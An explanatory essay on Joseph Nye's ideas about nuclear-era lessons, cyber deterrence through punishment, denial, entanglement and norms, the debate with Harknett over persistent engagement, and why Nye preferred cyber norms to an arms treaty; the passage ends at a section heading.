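# Joseph Nye on Cyber Norms and AI Arms Control

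## What did Nye think the nuclear era could teach about new technologies?

Joseph S. Nye Jr. (1937–2025) was an American political scientist who taught at Harvard University and held several posts in the US government. He is best known for the idea of soft power, a country's ability to get what it wants through attraction rather than coercion or payment. He also studied for nearly fifty years how governments that distrust each other come to restrain their use of dangerous technologies. He began with nuclear weapons, moved on to conflict in cyberspace, and late in life wrote a little about military artificial intelligence.

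Nye's ideas about newer technologies grew out of his work on nuclear technology. In the mid-1970s he took part in the Ford-Mitre project, a nuclear energy study sponsored by the Ford Foundation. Many governments then expected uranium to run short and planned to fuel reactors with plutonium, which can also be used in bombs. The study group thought the expected shortage was exaggerated and the plutonium plans were dangerous. President Jimmy Carter tended to agree, and from 1977 to 1979 Nye ran his non-proliferation policy, which aimed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987*, he recalled trying to talk France out of selling Pakistan a plant for extracting plutonium. The French resisted until he went to Paris, in July 1977 as he remembered it, and showed an official intelligence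 that Pakistan wanted a bomb. "If this is true, we'll have to change our position," the official said. He thought the French had learned something about their own long-term interest, rather than given in to American pressure.

Nye returned to government under President Bill Clinton, first as chairman (1993–94) of the National Intelligence Council, which prepares intelligence estimates for the president, and then as assistant secretary of defense for international security affairs (1994–95). He joined the Harvard faculty in 1964, was dean of the Kennedy School of Government from 1995 to 2004, and held the title of University Distinguished Service Professor. According to the Harvard Kennedy School obituary, he directed what is now the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs from 1985 to 1990. The Belfer Center's *Joseph S. Nye* page lists him as a former director, a board member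 and a faculty affiliate of its Future of Diplomacy Project, and gives his date of death as 6 May 2025.

Nye uses some terms from the nuclear period throughout his later writing. Deterrence means discouraging an action by making the actor believe that its costs will exceed its benefits; between the nuclear powers, that meant mainly the threat to strike back. A norm is a shared expectation of proper behaviour, not legally binding in itself. Arms control covers agreed limits on developing, possessing or using weapons, whether by treaty or by less formal means, and verification means checking that the parties keep to what they agreed. When the United States and the Soviet Union capped their long-range missiles in 1972, they verified compliance by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's efforts, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic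 Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). Cold War negotiators generally believed that they could limit only what they could verify, as Miller explains in the book chapter *Cyber Threats, Nuclear Analogies?* (2017). That rule is much easier to apply to missile silos than to computer code.

### The comparison and its limits

Nye (2011), in *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, began with the differences that weaken his comparison between nuclear and cyber weapons. Borrowing a point from the analyst Martin Libicki, he wrote that a major nuclear war could return the world to the Stone Age, while the loss of computer networks would return it to the economy of the 1990s. Cyber weapons posed no threat to human existence. Any nuclear explosion crosses a dramatic threshold, whereas a cyberattacker can do damage in small doses over time. A criminal can cheaply rent a botnet,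 a network of hijacked computers, but will have a hard time getting nuclear material. Private companies also own most of the internet and its infrastructure, and 90 percent of the American military's telephone and internet traffic ran over civilian networks.

Nye listed some technical resemblances between nuclear and cyber technologies, such as the attacker's advantage over the defender and the likelihood of cascading effects that nobody intended. He put more weight on how the people in charge learn. In his account, governments learn when new knowledge gradually changes what they take their national interest to be, and new policies follow. He had already studied this process between the superpowers in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (Nye, 1987), which distinguished five areas, from the destructive power of the weapons to the structure of the forces, and found a different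 degree of learning in each. The French official's change of mind in Paris fits this definition of learning well. The comparison with cyberspace is therefore between two sets of officials, each facing something they did not yet understand. It can hold even though the technologies are, as Nye told The CyberWire in an interview, "totally different". He said the better question was how long a society takes to begin to cope.

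### Four lessons about strategy at home

Nye drew ten lessons from the nuclear era, four general and six about cooperation between states. The first was that early strategy is difficult while a technology is still changing. In 1946 strategists assumed that atomic bombs would stay scarce, and the theorist Bernard Brodie and others concluded that having more of them would not guarantee an advantage. The hydrogen bomb overturned that assumption within a few years. Destructive power became practically unlimited, warheads shrank enough to fit on intercontinental missiles, and the time for a response fell below an hour. Nye thought the explosive growth of the Web had a similar effect on early computer security, whose specialists had concentrated on code and networks.

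Strategists also had very little evidence. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, so they had no nuclear wars against which to test their theories. In a Pentagon argument of the early 1960s, Alain Enthoven, one of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's young civilian analysts, told an officer: "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have." The civilians had no experience of nuclear war either, and they filled the gap with calculations from economics. Nye, following the writer Fred Kaplan, complained that expensive conclusions rested on abstract formulas. He also cited Henry Kissinger's 1979 warning that American nuclear weakness would make Soviet risk-taking "exponentially increase". In Nye's judgement, the opposite happened.

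Cyber strategists have more experience to draw on than nuclear strategists did, because criminals and spies attack networks all the time and defenders can study what works. But as of 2011 no one had seen a cyber war, so strategists could only guess how one might escalate. Nye defined cyber war as hostile action in cyberspace whose effects amplify or match major physical violence.

Nye draws his lesson about soldiers and civilians from the early control of American nuclear weapons. After 1945 American politicians created civilian bodies to control atomic energy, but operational control of the deployed weapons passed to Strategic Air Command, under General Curtis LeMay. In 1957 Robert Sprague, deputy director of a civilian committee examining the vulnerability of American nuclear forces, raised the issue with LeMay. LeMay was not too concerned, because if he saw the Russians massing their planes,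 he would destroy them before they left the ground. Sprague was stunned and objected that this was not national policy. LeMay replied, "I don't care. It's my policy. That's what I'm going to do."

Nye took the exchange from Kaplan's history. The general's boast does not prove what he would have done, but the exchange shows that a senior investigator learned only by chance, twelve years into the nuclear age, that the commander with the bombs had a private plan to use them first. The formal plans were little more reassuring. When President Dwight Eisenhower ordered a single integrated war plan in 1960, the command produced a strike of 2,164 megatons on the Soviet Union and China together. Civilian theorists discussed limited strikes as moves in a bargaining process, but Nye doubted that these would have looked very limited from Moscow. He saw a similar problem ahead in cyberspace, where commanders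 would have even less time to consult anyone.

The last of Nye's general lessons was that civilian uses complicate security policy, which he knew from experience. Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme promoted nuclear energy around the world, which built up a lobby for it and helped India get the materials for its 1974 nuclear explosion. The American bodies meant to control the technology became its promoters. Nye recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting interview that when the Carter administration moved to slow the use of plutonium, a man from a large nuclear company said he would do his best to get Nye fired. The commercial interest in the internet is far bigger, since private activity is what policy has to protect. Companies have a reason to hide intrusions from customers and shareholders, which leaves the government short of data and the country with less security than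 it needs.

### Six lessons about rivals

Most of the international lessons describe how enemies come to agree. They may reach the same belief separately, long before they cooperate. Nikita Khrushchev recalled that he could not sleep for several days after learning the facts about nuclear weapons, and then became convinced that "we could never possibly use these weapons". American leaders were separately growing more aware of the same danger, but the two governments did not jointly declare until 1985 that nobody could win a nuclear war. Learning also tends to happen in bursts, often after a crisis, and faster on some issues than others. Washington and Moscow were cooperating against the spread of nuclear weapons by the mid-1960s, years before they limited their own arsenals.

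Nye wanted military officers to take part in such contacts. Early in the strategic arms talks, Soviet officers complained that the Americans kept discussing sensitive military information in front of the Soviet delegation's civilians. This had the useful effect of getting Soviet officers and civilians to talk to each other. Nye also argued that deterrence involves more than retaliation, a point he later developed at length.

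The remaining lesson, the most practical of the ten, is to begin arms control with problems that third parties cause. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which ended nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, was in Nye's view largely an environmental treaty, and each side could easily detect a breach. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 aimed at countries that did not yet have the bomb. Both superpowers gained from each agreement, and neither had to give the other an advantage. Nye therefore proposed starting with criminals and terrorists in cyberspace. States might accept responsibility for attacks that cross their territory and help one another trace them, and cooperation might later extend to the states' own actions.

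The 1963 treaty supports Nye's view of the first step, but offers less support for the second. Kimball and Boese point out in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that nuclear testing moved underground and continued for three more decades. President John F. Kennedy had won the support of his military chiefs by promising them an aggressive underground testing programme. The treaty also shows that an easy agreement can weaken political support for a harder one. It ended the fallout, the visible part of the arms race that people feared most, and so reduced public pressure for a complete ban, which negotiators did not finish until 1996.

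The cyber version is also weakened by Nye's own observation that Russia and China had encouraged "patriotic hackers" while denying any part in their work. A government that finds such people useful has little reason to help catch them, and they are hardly a third party. Nye hoped that governments would change their minds as hackers harmed them too, since Russian criminals had begun to attack targets inside Russia and the authorities there had begun to lose patience. This was a reasonable hope in 2011, but it depended on whom the hackers chose to attack.

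### The two-decade claim

Nye dated the steps by which states learned to control nuclear weapons, starting with the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the plan called for automatic punishment of violators and the elimination of the American stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb. The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan on 31 December 1946, but the Soviet Union opposed it in the Security Council. In Nye's reading, Moscow would not lock itself into technological inferiority. The test ban came eighteen years after Hiroshima and the Non-Proliferation Treaty twenty-three. The superpowers did not restrict their own arsenals until 1972, twenty-seven years after Hiroshima. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation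 Talks (SALT I)*, one treaty limited missile defences and an interim agreement capped long-range missiles.

Nye concluded from these dates that international norms develop slowly, a claim he repeated for years. In *Is Cybersecurity Like Arms Control?* (The Huffington Post, 2015), he wrote that norms for nuclear technology took two decades to develop and that cyberspace was nearing the same point. He used the figure again in *The End of Cyber-Anarchy?* (Foreign Affairs, 2022) to answer sceptics who thought cyber norms were unrealistic.

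Two decades is a fair rough description of the nuclear case, but one case cannot show that this interval is usual, and Nye's other examples do not match it. Nye (2017), in *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict*, also discusses the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons. The Protocol came seven years after the end of the First World War, while a ban on possessing biological weapons came only in the 1970s. In the same paper, he concedes that theories of how norms spread offer "no metric for measuring time" and no guarantee that the process will be completed.

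The starting date is a problem too. The nuclear age began with Hiroshima, but cyberspace has no such clear beginning because, as Miller observes, it grew over decades as a civilian technology and brought its vulnerabilities with it. Nye himself used different starting dates. Early in the 2011 article, he placed cyber strategy at the equivalent of 1960, fifteen years into the nuclear age. By the conclusion, he was counting from the birth of the Web, two decades earlier, and asking whether a turning point was near. In 2017 he counted from the late 1990s and again got about two decades. Because the start can move and the finish can fall anywhere between 1963 and 1972, the claim is very hard to prove wrong.

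The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 may explain the 1963 treaty better than the passage of time does. In Kimball and Boese's account, test ban talks opened in 1958 and kept stalling over inspections. In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed banning only atmospheric tests, which would not require inspectors, but the Soviet Union refused. Thirteen months later the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a similar limited ban, and the negotiators finished in ten days. The Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes Glenn Seaborg, who led the US Atomic Energy Commission at the time, as recalling that Kennedy was far more devoted to arms control after the crisis.

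The crisis was probably not the only reason for the 1963 test ban. Moscow had only just resumed atmospheric testing when it rejected the 1961 offer, but by 1963 it had carried out a great many tests. Fear of fallout had also been growing since the 1950s. More than eight years of difficult negotiation preceded the signing, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Without that preparation, the leaders would have had no worked-out proposal to take up when they finally wanted one.

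Nye's lesson about lumpy learning names the missile crisis as the event from which Kennedy and Khrushchev drew conclusions about cooperation. That explains the 1963 treaty better than the passing of two decades does, but it also makes the forecast for cyberspace less hopeful. In 2011 Nye observed that cyberspace had not yet had a major crisis. If it took a crisis to turn years of talks into a treaty, cyber diplomats could negotiate for twenty or thirty years without reaching one.

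## How did Nye think cyberattacks could be deterred?

Nye thought governments could discourage cyberattacks without waiting for a crisis or a treaty. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (Nye, 2017) describes four means: punishment, denial, entanglement and norms. Punishment is the threat of retaliation, and denial is defence and quick recovery that make an attack look futile or not worth the effort. Entanglement is interdependence that makes a successful attack hurt the attacker as well as the victim. Purists would not call entanglement or norms deterrence, so Nye also used a wider word, dissuasion, for everything that discourages an attack. He considered the choice of label mainly semantic and cared more about whether a given means made an attack seem less worthwhile to the attacker.

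Nye believed that people misjudge cyber deterrence because they compare it to nuclear deterrence during the Cold War. The United States aims to prevent every nuclear attack, but governments don't expect to prevent every crime. They still consider it worthwhile to catch some offenders and make crime harder for others. The Pentagon alone reported more than 10 million attempted intrusions a day, most of them trivial. Each would count as a failure by the nuclear standard, but if cyberattacks are treated like crime, deterrence should be judged by how many serious attacks it prevents.

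That standard is fairer, but it also makes success hard to detect. Journalists had reported that Russia and China had planted malicious code in the American power grid, yet neither country had used it to shut the grid down. Deterrence may have held them back, or they may have had no reason to attack. Nye admitted that it is always difficult to show that deterrence caused restraint in a particular case.

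### Knowing who did it

To deter attacks by threatening retaliation, a state must be able to identify the attacker. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, wrote in 2010 that a missile "comes with a return address" and a computer virus generally does not. Attackers can work through servers in several countries, use proxies and plant false clues. Even an investigator who finds the right machine may not know who gave the order. Nye cited the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, which many people blamed on Russia. By 2015 the US Justice Department had traced the theft to a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American, so quick retaliation against Russia would have punished the wrong party.

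Nye treated attribution as a matter of degree, because different audiences need different amounts of proof. The defending government wants high confidence, since a third party may be trying to provoke a fight. It can use spies and intercepted messages as well as evidence from the network. The public, at home and abroad, may need convincing that retaliation is just, but the evidence that would convince them may reveal how the government got it. After North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, Washington at first held back its evidence, and many technical experts doubted the accusation. Their doubts eased after a leak suggested that American spies were already inside North Korean networks, but it also exposed a valuable source.

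The other audience is the attacker, who knows what it did but not how much the victim can find out. This audience matters most for deterrence, which works on the attacker's expectations. A government that thinks it has a fair chance of being caught may hold back even if nobody could prove the case in court. Blagden, of the University of Exeter, also argues that anonymity does not rule out deterrence by retaliation. His argument concerns coercion, in which an attacker harms the victim to change its behaviour. A coercer has to make its wishes known, which narrows the list of suspects, while a spy or saboteur need not reveal anything.

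### Punishment and denial

Nye agreed with Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, that the response to a cyberattack need not be another cyberattack. Work made the point at a Senate hearing in 2015, after Senator Angus King complained that the United States was fighting a cyber war with its hands tied. "We would never build a destroyer without guns," King said. Nye borrowed Martin Libicki's ladder of possible responses, which starts with diplomatic and economic measures and rises through cyber operations to physical and finally nuclear force.

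Nye's historical example of a successful threat of punishment is chemical weapons in the Second World War. President Franklin Roosevelt declared that the United States would use them only if its enemies did first. Hitler never used them against Britain or the United States, which could have answered in kind, though Japan used them against China. The threat worked because each side knew the other had the weapons. Cyber weapons are harder to display, since a defender who learns how one works can patch the flaw it relies on. Nye noticed that this also lets a victim punish an attacker it can't identify, by publishing the attacker's code and making an expensive weapon worthless.

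Threats also have to be believable. In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, a review of Nye's article, Valeriano (2017) called credibility a more critical problem than those Nye had discussed, because there have been so few serious cyber incidents to judge threats by. Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell whether a threat worked, as the Russian operation against the 2016 American presidential election shows. President Barack Obama reportedly warned Vladimir Putin in September, and Washington sent another warning over a special hotline eight days before the vote. Russian hacking seemed to slow, and the administration called this a success. Critics replied that Russia had already got most of what it wanted.

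Denial does not depend on knowing who the attacker is. It works partly by wasting the attacker's time and money, and partly through resilience, the ability to recover. Measures range from expensive ones, such as stockpiling spare generators and transformers, to cheap ones, such as teaching military crews to navigate by the stars in case they lose satellite positioning. Nye thought basic security could stop most unsophisticated attackers and leave the government free to concentrate on the most skilled. He did not expect it to stop a major intelligence agency, which could get through most defences with time and effort.

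Nye suggested that Japan might have judged the consequences of attacking Pearl Harbor more accurately if it had better understood American resilience. Uribe, Apolis and colleagues (2019), in the Sandia National Laboratories report *Paradigms and Challenges for Deterrence in Cyberspace*, are less optimistic about the same case, because the United States was resilient in 1941 and Japan attacked anyway. Resilience can limit damage even if nobody noticed it beforehand, but it deters attackers only if they know about it.

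Valeriano doubted denial for a more practical reason, which was that networks have too many ways in, many of them through outside contractors or human error. Soesanto (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited*, adds that the available data show no correlation between what organisations spend on security and how often attackers break in. Nye's claim for denial therefore depends mainly on its logic, though the missing correlation does little to refute it, because organisations that expect more attacks probably spend more too.

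### Entanglement and norms

Uribe and colleagues explain entanglement by comparing it to two enemies in a rowboat, neither of whom will drill a hole in the other's side. Nye's own example is from 2009, when the Chinese military wanted its government to sell part of its huge dollar reserves in retaliation for American arms sales to Taiwan. The central bank objected that the sale would cost China dearly, and the government sided with the bank. Nye expected similar reasoning to discourage a Chinese attack on the American power grid, since damage to the American economy would spread to China's.

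The example shows that officials consider interdependence and that one part of a government can use it to restrain another, but not that they would do so before a cyberattack. Selling dollars would have been a public act, and the bank could estimate the loss. A military unit planting code in a foreign network may not consult the central bank. Nye partly conceded this when he wrote that China's cyber units may see the risks differently from its economic officials.

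Nye also answered the old objection that trade did not prevent the First World War. He replied that European leaders in 1914 expected a short, cheap war and would probably have chosen differently had they foreseen the result. Trade between Japan and the United States did not prevent Pearl Harbor either, and the American embargo helped to cause the attack by making Japan fear economic strangulation. Interdependence can therefore encourage restraint while the benefits last, but it can also lead a country to take risks when the other side threatens to cut them off.

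Soesanto rejects entanglement outright because "there are no friends in cyberspace." He points out that close allies spy on each other, that suspected North Korean hackers targeted Chinese security researchers even though North Korea depends on China, and that Chinese commercial spying continued after the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi Jinping. These cases weaken Nye's argument less than Soesanto supposes, because Nye expected entanglement to prevent major attacks, and stealing a document does not wreck the victim's economy.

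Soesanto's strongest example is Triton, malicious software found at a Saudi oil refinery in 2017. Its makers designed it to disable the systems that prevent industrial accidents, so the sabotage could have killed people. The security company FireEye concluded with high confidence that a Russian government research institute had supported the intrusion. Russia was courting Saudi Arabia at the time. But it probably would not have lost much from damage to one Saudi refinery, and countries can be on good terms without being entangled in Nye's sense.

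Norms deter attacks because breaking them damages the attacker's reputation, and with it the attacker's soft power. In 1954 and 1955 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Eisenhower that defending Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, and later some islands near Taiwan, would require nuclear weapons. Eisenhower refused. The American army then regarded small nuclear weapons as fairly normal and had a nuclear gun light enough for troops in the field. Over the following decades a norm against using nuclear weapons grew into a taboo, which Nye thought any leader would now have to weigh. He was less sure that it would restrain North Korea, or anyone in a desperate position. He hoped for a similar taboo on cyberattacks against certain targets, such as civilian power supplies.

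Nye contradicted himself on whether norms need attribution. He first wrote that attribution was not a large factor in denial, entanglement or normative taboos, but eight pages later he wrote that norms, unlike entanglement, need some degree of it. The later statement fits his theory better, because an attack damages a state's reputation only if others believe that the state carried it out. A norm could also restrain an anonymous attacker who believed in it, but Nye's argument was about reputation rather than conscience. In a 2019 column in the Taipei Times, he said that attribution was unimportant for denial and entanglement, and did not include norms.

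### Which attackers, and which attacks

Nye said that whether deterrence works in cyberspace "depends on how, who, and what." He summarised this in a table, roughly reproduced below.

| Means | Who it may deter | What it may deter |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | States and non-state actors | Major uses of force; sanctions may deter lesser attacks |
| Denial | Small states and non-state actors, but not the most capable intruders | Some crime and hacking; imperfect against advanced states |
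| Entanglement | Major states such as China; North Korea less so | Major uses of force and major attacks short of force |
| Norms | Major states; rogue states less so; some non-state actors | Breaches of the laws of war, attacks on civilians, cybercrime |

The worst attacks may therefore be the easiest to deter. The states most able to carry them out also have the most to lose, and a victim is more likely to retaliate for a wrecked power grid than for stolen emails. Uribe and colleagues add that severe attacks should be easier to trace because few attackers can do severe damage, though they offer this as a reasonable expectation and do not measure it. Much of what states do to one another is less severe and falls in what Nye called the grey zone between peace and war.

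A small formula can show how the four means work together. It is an illustration and does not come from Nye. Suppose that an attack pays if

(1 − d)(B − E) > a(P + N)

where d is the chance that defence stops the attack, B is the benefit if it succeeds, and E is the cost that a successful attacker inflicts on itself through entanglement. On the other side, a is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, P is the punishment and N is the loss of reputation.

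Suppose B is 100, d is 0.3, P is 80, N is 20 and a is 0.2. A state that depends heavily on its victim, with E at 80, has an expected gain of 14 and an expected loss of 20, so it does not attack. An isolated state, with E at 0, has the same expected loss but an expected gain of 70, so it attacks. Either better attribution or better defence would deter the isolated state. Raising a alone to 0.9 would increase its expected loss to 90, and raising d alone to 0.85 would cut its expected gain to 15.

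These are big improvements. All else being equal, the isolated state keeps attacking until the chance of attribution passes 70 percent or the chance of a successful defence passes 80 percent. The numbers also represent the attacker's beliefs, which may be wrong and may differ among officials in the same government.

The formula assumes that a failed attack brings the same punishment as a successful one, which makes denial look more effective than it is. No government retaliates for millions of failed intrusions a day. If only successful attacks have consequences, the chance of success multiplies both the gains and the losses, so it cancels out. The isolated state would compare a gain of 100 with a loss of 20 however good the defence was, and would keep trying. Denial could then deter it only by making each attempt take more time and money, so Nye's point about wasting the attacker's time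 and money matters more than the percentage of attacks a defence stops.

### Harknett's objection

Richard Harknett, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati who had spent 2016 as scholar in residence at US Cyber Command, thought deterrence was the wrong strategy for cyberspace. In a 2017 interview with C4ISRNET, *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm*, he argued that deterrence succeeds when nothing happens, but in cyberspace something is always happening. Everyone is connected to everyone else, and each new version of a program changes the conditions under which they compete. A defender can stop an attack but cannot wear the attacker down. He concluded that a country becomes secure by keeping the initiative, which means finding its own weaknesses before others do and exploiting theirs. He said that adversaries of the United States had grown more aggressive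 while it held back and relied on deterrence.

Harknett and Nye (2017) debated this question in *Is Deterrence Possible in Cyberspace?*, published in the correspondence pages of International Security. The following year, US Cyber Command adopted much of Harknett's approach, calling it persistent engagement, which means continuous small-scale operations against adversaries' networks. In the Taipei Times column, Nye replied that the doctrine's supporters had set up a "false dichotomy" between persistent engagement and deterrence. Operations that disrupt an attacker also make its attacks take more effort and resources, which can strengthen deterrence. He thought such operations might be especially useful against a country like North Korea, where entanglement has little effect. But he worried about escalation and wanted governments to talk to their rivals explicitly, whereas the doctrine's supporters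 often relied on each side inferring the limits from the other's behaviour. He called persistent engagement "a useful addition to the arsenal."

Harknett's argument is strong against anyone who expects deterrence to work in cyberspace as it does with nuclear weapons, but Nye did not expect that. Constant cyberattacks do not prove that deterrence has failed, any more than constant crime proves that a police force has failed. The two men also agreed more than their language suggests. Harknett (2018) told the Senate Armed Services Committee that American cyber teams could eventually have a deterrent effect if they acted rather than just threatened to act. They disagreed mainly about what a country should do every day below the level of armed attack, where Harknett wanted constant operations and Nye wanted a mixture of means.

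Nye's position is hard to disprove if every case of restraint counts as evidence for dissuasion and every attack counts as the kind of failure one expects when deterring crime. He could have met this objection by predicting which kinds of attack would become rarer, and by how much.

The evidence on persistent engagement is mixed. Before the 2018 congressional elections, Cyber Command sent messages to Russian military intelligence operatives and temporarily disrupted the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation. In 2020 it interfered with Trickbot, a botnet that officials feared might disrupt the presidential election. Soesanto notes that both the agency and Trickbot recovered, and that the public record does not show whether these operations deterred anyone or just made enemies angrier. He adds that the known operations were occasional and carefully timed, whereas Harknett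 had called for continuous contact. Klimburg objects more broadly that the doctrine in effect encourages cyber conflict, and that its supporters never explained why deterrence had failed.

American policy ended up closer to Nye's mixture than to a choice between deterrence and persistent engagement. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which advised on national cyber strategy, proposed "layered cyber deterrence", which included persistent engagement. Researchers have also kept Nye's wider list of means. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (2026) adds norms and entanglement to punishment and denial, along with reassurance and incentives for the adversary.

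### Machine learning and the defender

Nye expected the balance among the four means to change with technology. He wrote in 2017, and again in 2019, that better forensics might strengthen punishment and that encryption or machine learning might strengthen denial. AI models can now find serious flaws in widely used software, so defenders have the kind of tool he had in mind. If they find and fix a flaw first, they also disable any secret weapon that depended on it, much as a victim does by publishing an attacker's code.

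Nye's forecast covered only the benefit to defenders, but the same models can also find flaws for attackers. Who benefits depends largely on how fast people install the repairs. A company that updates its software automatically may become a much harder target, but power stations and refineries often cannot do that safely. Soesanto quotes Robert M. Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, as saying that patching has shut down more oil and power sites than Iran, China and Russia put together. An operator who must wait months to install an update safely gains little from learning about the flaw early, while an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it at once.

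## Why did Nye prefer norms to a cyber arms treaty, and have the norms held?

Norms were one of the four means by which Nye hoped to discourage cyberattacks, and his alternative to a cyber arms treaty. His first argument against a treaty was that cyber weapons are hard to define. In his 2017 article on deterrence, he wrote that a single line of code may separate a weapon from a harmless program. Sometimes the code is identical and only the user's intent differs. For example, a company can test its own network with the same program that a spy uses to break into it.

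If governments did agree on a definition, inspectors would still have to check that a country had no stockpile, which Nye considered virtually impossible. Even if they managed it, the country could quickly rebuild the stockpile, since its programmers would still know how. A ban on possessing cyber weapons would therefore give its members little reason to trust one another.

Nye concluded that a taboo should protect certain targets rather than prohibit certain weapons. The United States had proposed that states should not use cyber means in peacetime to damage one another's critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. Checking compliance with this rule doesn't require searching military computers, because people notice when a power grid fails. Investigators still have to find out why it failed and who caused it, which can be hard but is far easier than proving that a secret program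 does not exist. The rule also extends the laws of war's ban on deliberate attacks on civilians, which governments already accept.

The Biological Weapons Convention, one of Nye's own precedents, seems to weaken his case against a ban on possessing cyber weapons. The convention bans possession, yet it has no inspectors and leaves members to report suspected violations to the UN Security Council. It also allows germs and toxins for peaceful uses such as vaccine research, so whether possession is legal depends on its purpose. Nye still thought the convention restrained states, so he accepted that a ban can be worth having even if nobody can verify it. He also remarked that states limited biological weapons partly because the benefits of using them were uncertain. This is a better reason to treat cyber weapons differently, because spies and armed forces use cyber tools all the time and would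 be much less willing to give them up.

Nye proposed one way to reduce stockpiles without inspections. In *The world needs an arms control treaty for cybersecurity* (Nye, 2015), which despite its title rejects a treaty on the nuclear model, he discussed "zero-days", software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. If the United States disclosed the ones it found, companies could repair them, and it would disarm itself, other countries and criminals at once. But a rival would keep any flaw that American agencies had missed, so the value of disclosure depends on how much the two countries' stockpiles overlap.

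### Many agreements instead of one treaty

Russia first proposed a UN treaty against electronic and information weapons in 1998, as Nye (2018) recounted in *How Will New Cybersecurity Norms Develop?* China and other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security group, later also pressed for one. The United States thought such a treaty would be unverifiable and saw the proposal as an attempt to limit American capabilities.

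The two sides also disagreed about what security should cover. Russia and China speak of "information security", which includes control over what people can read. *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities* (Nye, 2014) gives the example of an email to China from Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government has banned. The American government could not stop the message without violating its constitution's free speech protections. A treaty on Russian and Chinese terms might have restricted what dissidents could say, in addition to restricting cyberattacks.

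More broadly, Nye argued that a single treaty for all of cyberspace could make cooperation harder. Countries that disagree about espionage or the laws of war can still work together against crime if they keep the issues separate. He called the existing arrangement a regime complex, meaning a loosely linked set of norms and institutions between a single body of law and complete fragmentation. In 2017 he sorted its parts into nine categories by how many states take part and how formal the restraint is.

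| | Agreements | State practice | Norms and codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | ICANN, which manages internet domain names | Routing practices and exchanges | The UN Group of Governmental Experts |
| Several states | The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime | Groups of like-minded states | The G20 and regional organisations |
| Two states | The US–China agreement on commercial espionage | Entanglement and self-restraint | Confidence-building measures; the US–Russia hotline |

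The categories are loose. ICANN, for example, is a non-profit corporation, not an agreement between states. But the table shows how a restraint might spread from one cell to another. After the United States and China agreed to limit commercial espionage, the G20 took up the same idea, as did China in talks with several other governments.

Nye thought the norms worked better in some areas than in others. In 2014 he rated the rules for domain names high on coherence, acceptance and compliance, and the rules for espionage low on all three. He rated compliance with the rules for war and sabotage low in his table but called it "mixed" in the text. The norms he thought weakest therefore covered the issues where a treaty would matter most.

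### Why states might keep a norm

In a 2022 Foreign Affairs article, Nye gave four main reasons why governments might let a norm constrain them: coordination, prudence, reputation and domestic pressure.

Coordination is the easiest to explain. Even states that have not ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, including the United States, treat a 12-mile limit as customary law in disputes about territorial waters, because everyone benefits from knowing where the limit is. Likewise, states mostly avoid attacking the domain name system, which computers use to find one another, because a government that broke it would lose its own connections too.

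Nye thought that prudence, the fear of unpredictable consequences, was part of the reason Eisenhower refused to use nuclear weapons in 1954 and 1955, and that such restraint gradually became a norm. Yet Eisenhower would not sign a pledge against using them first, because he wanted the Soviet Union to fear a nuclear response if its larger conventional forces invaded. The nuclear taboo therefore grew out of leaders' restraint at a time when they refused to promise it. Governments endorsed cyber norms that they had not yet begun to follow, so the nuclear case is weak evidence that they will come to follow them.

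Nye's other example of prudence was privateering. Eighteenth-century navies used privately owned ships to attack enemy trade, but governments struggled to control them and turned against the practice in the following century. Nye imagined that states might similarly tire of using criminals and volunteers as hackers. But governments openly licensed privateers, whereas they use hackers partly to deny involvement. European powers also confirmed the end of privateering in a treaty, the Paris Declaration of 1856, so even if a norm came first, governments still thought it worth making into law.

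Nye's evidence about reputation came from the norms against chemical and biological weapons, and he acknowledged violations. The Soviet Union kept developing biological weapons after it joined the ban, and Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad used chemical weapons against their own people. Nye counted both men's attacks as breaches of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Saddam gassed Iraqi Kurds in 1988, five years before governments signed it. Nye thought the norms still mattered because violators had to work in secret and risked condemnation if caught. In 2014, foreign governments arranged the removal of most of Assad's declared chemical weapons. This penalized Assad, but only after he had used such weapons to kill people, so it is better evidence that norms help states respond to attacks than that norms prevent them.

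Domestic pressure helped to end slavery and spread human rights. Nye borrowed a theory from political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, in which campaigners first promote a norm, acceptance spreads quickly after a tipping point, and eventually people take the norm for granted. In 2017 he placed cyber norms in the first stage, perhaps entering the second, and said that only narrow elites had absorbed them. He expected more pressure once hacking began to kill people. In a statement attached to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace* (2022), he named coordination, reputation and prudence but not domestic pressure. Domestic pressure is probably the weakest of the four for cyber norms, because voters have little influence over the governments that Western states most often accuse of attacks.

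### What governments promised, and what happened

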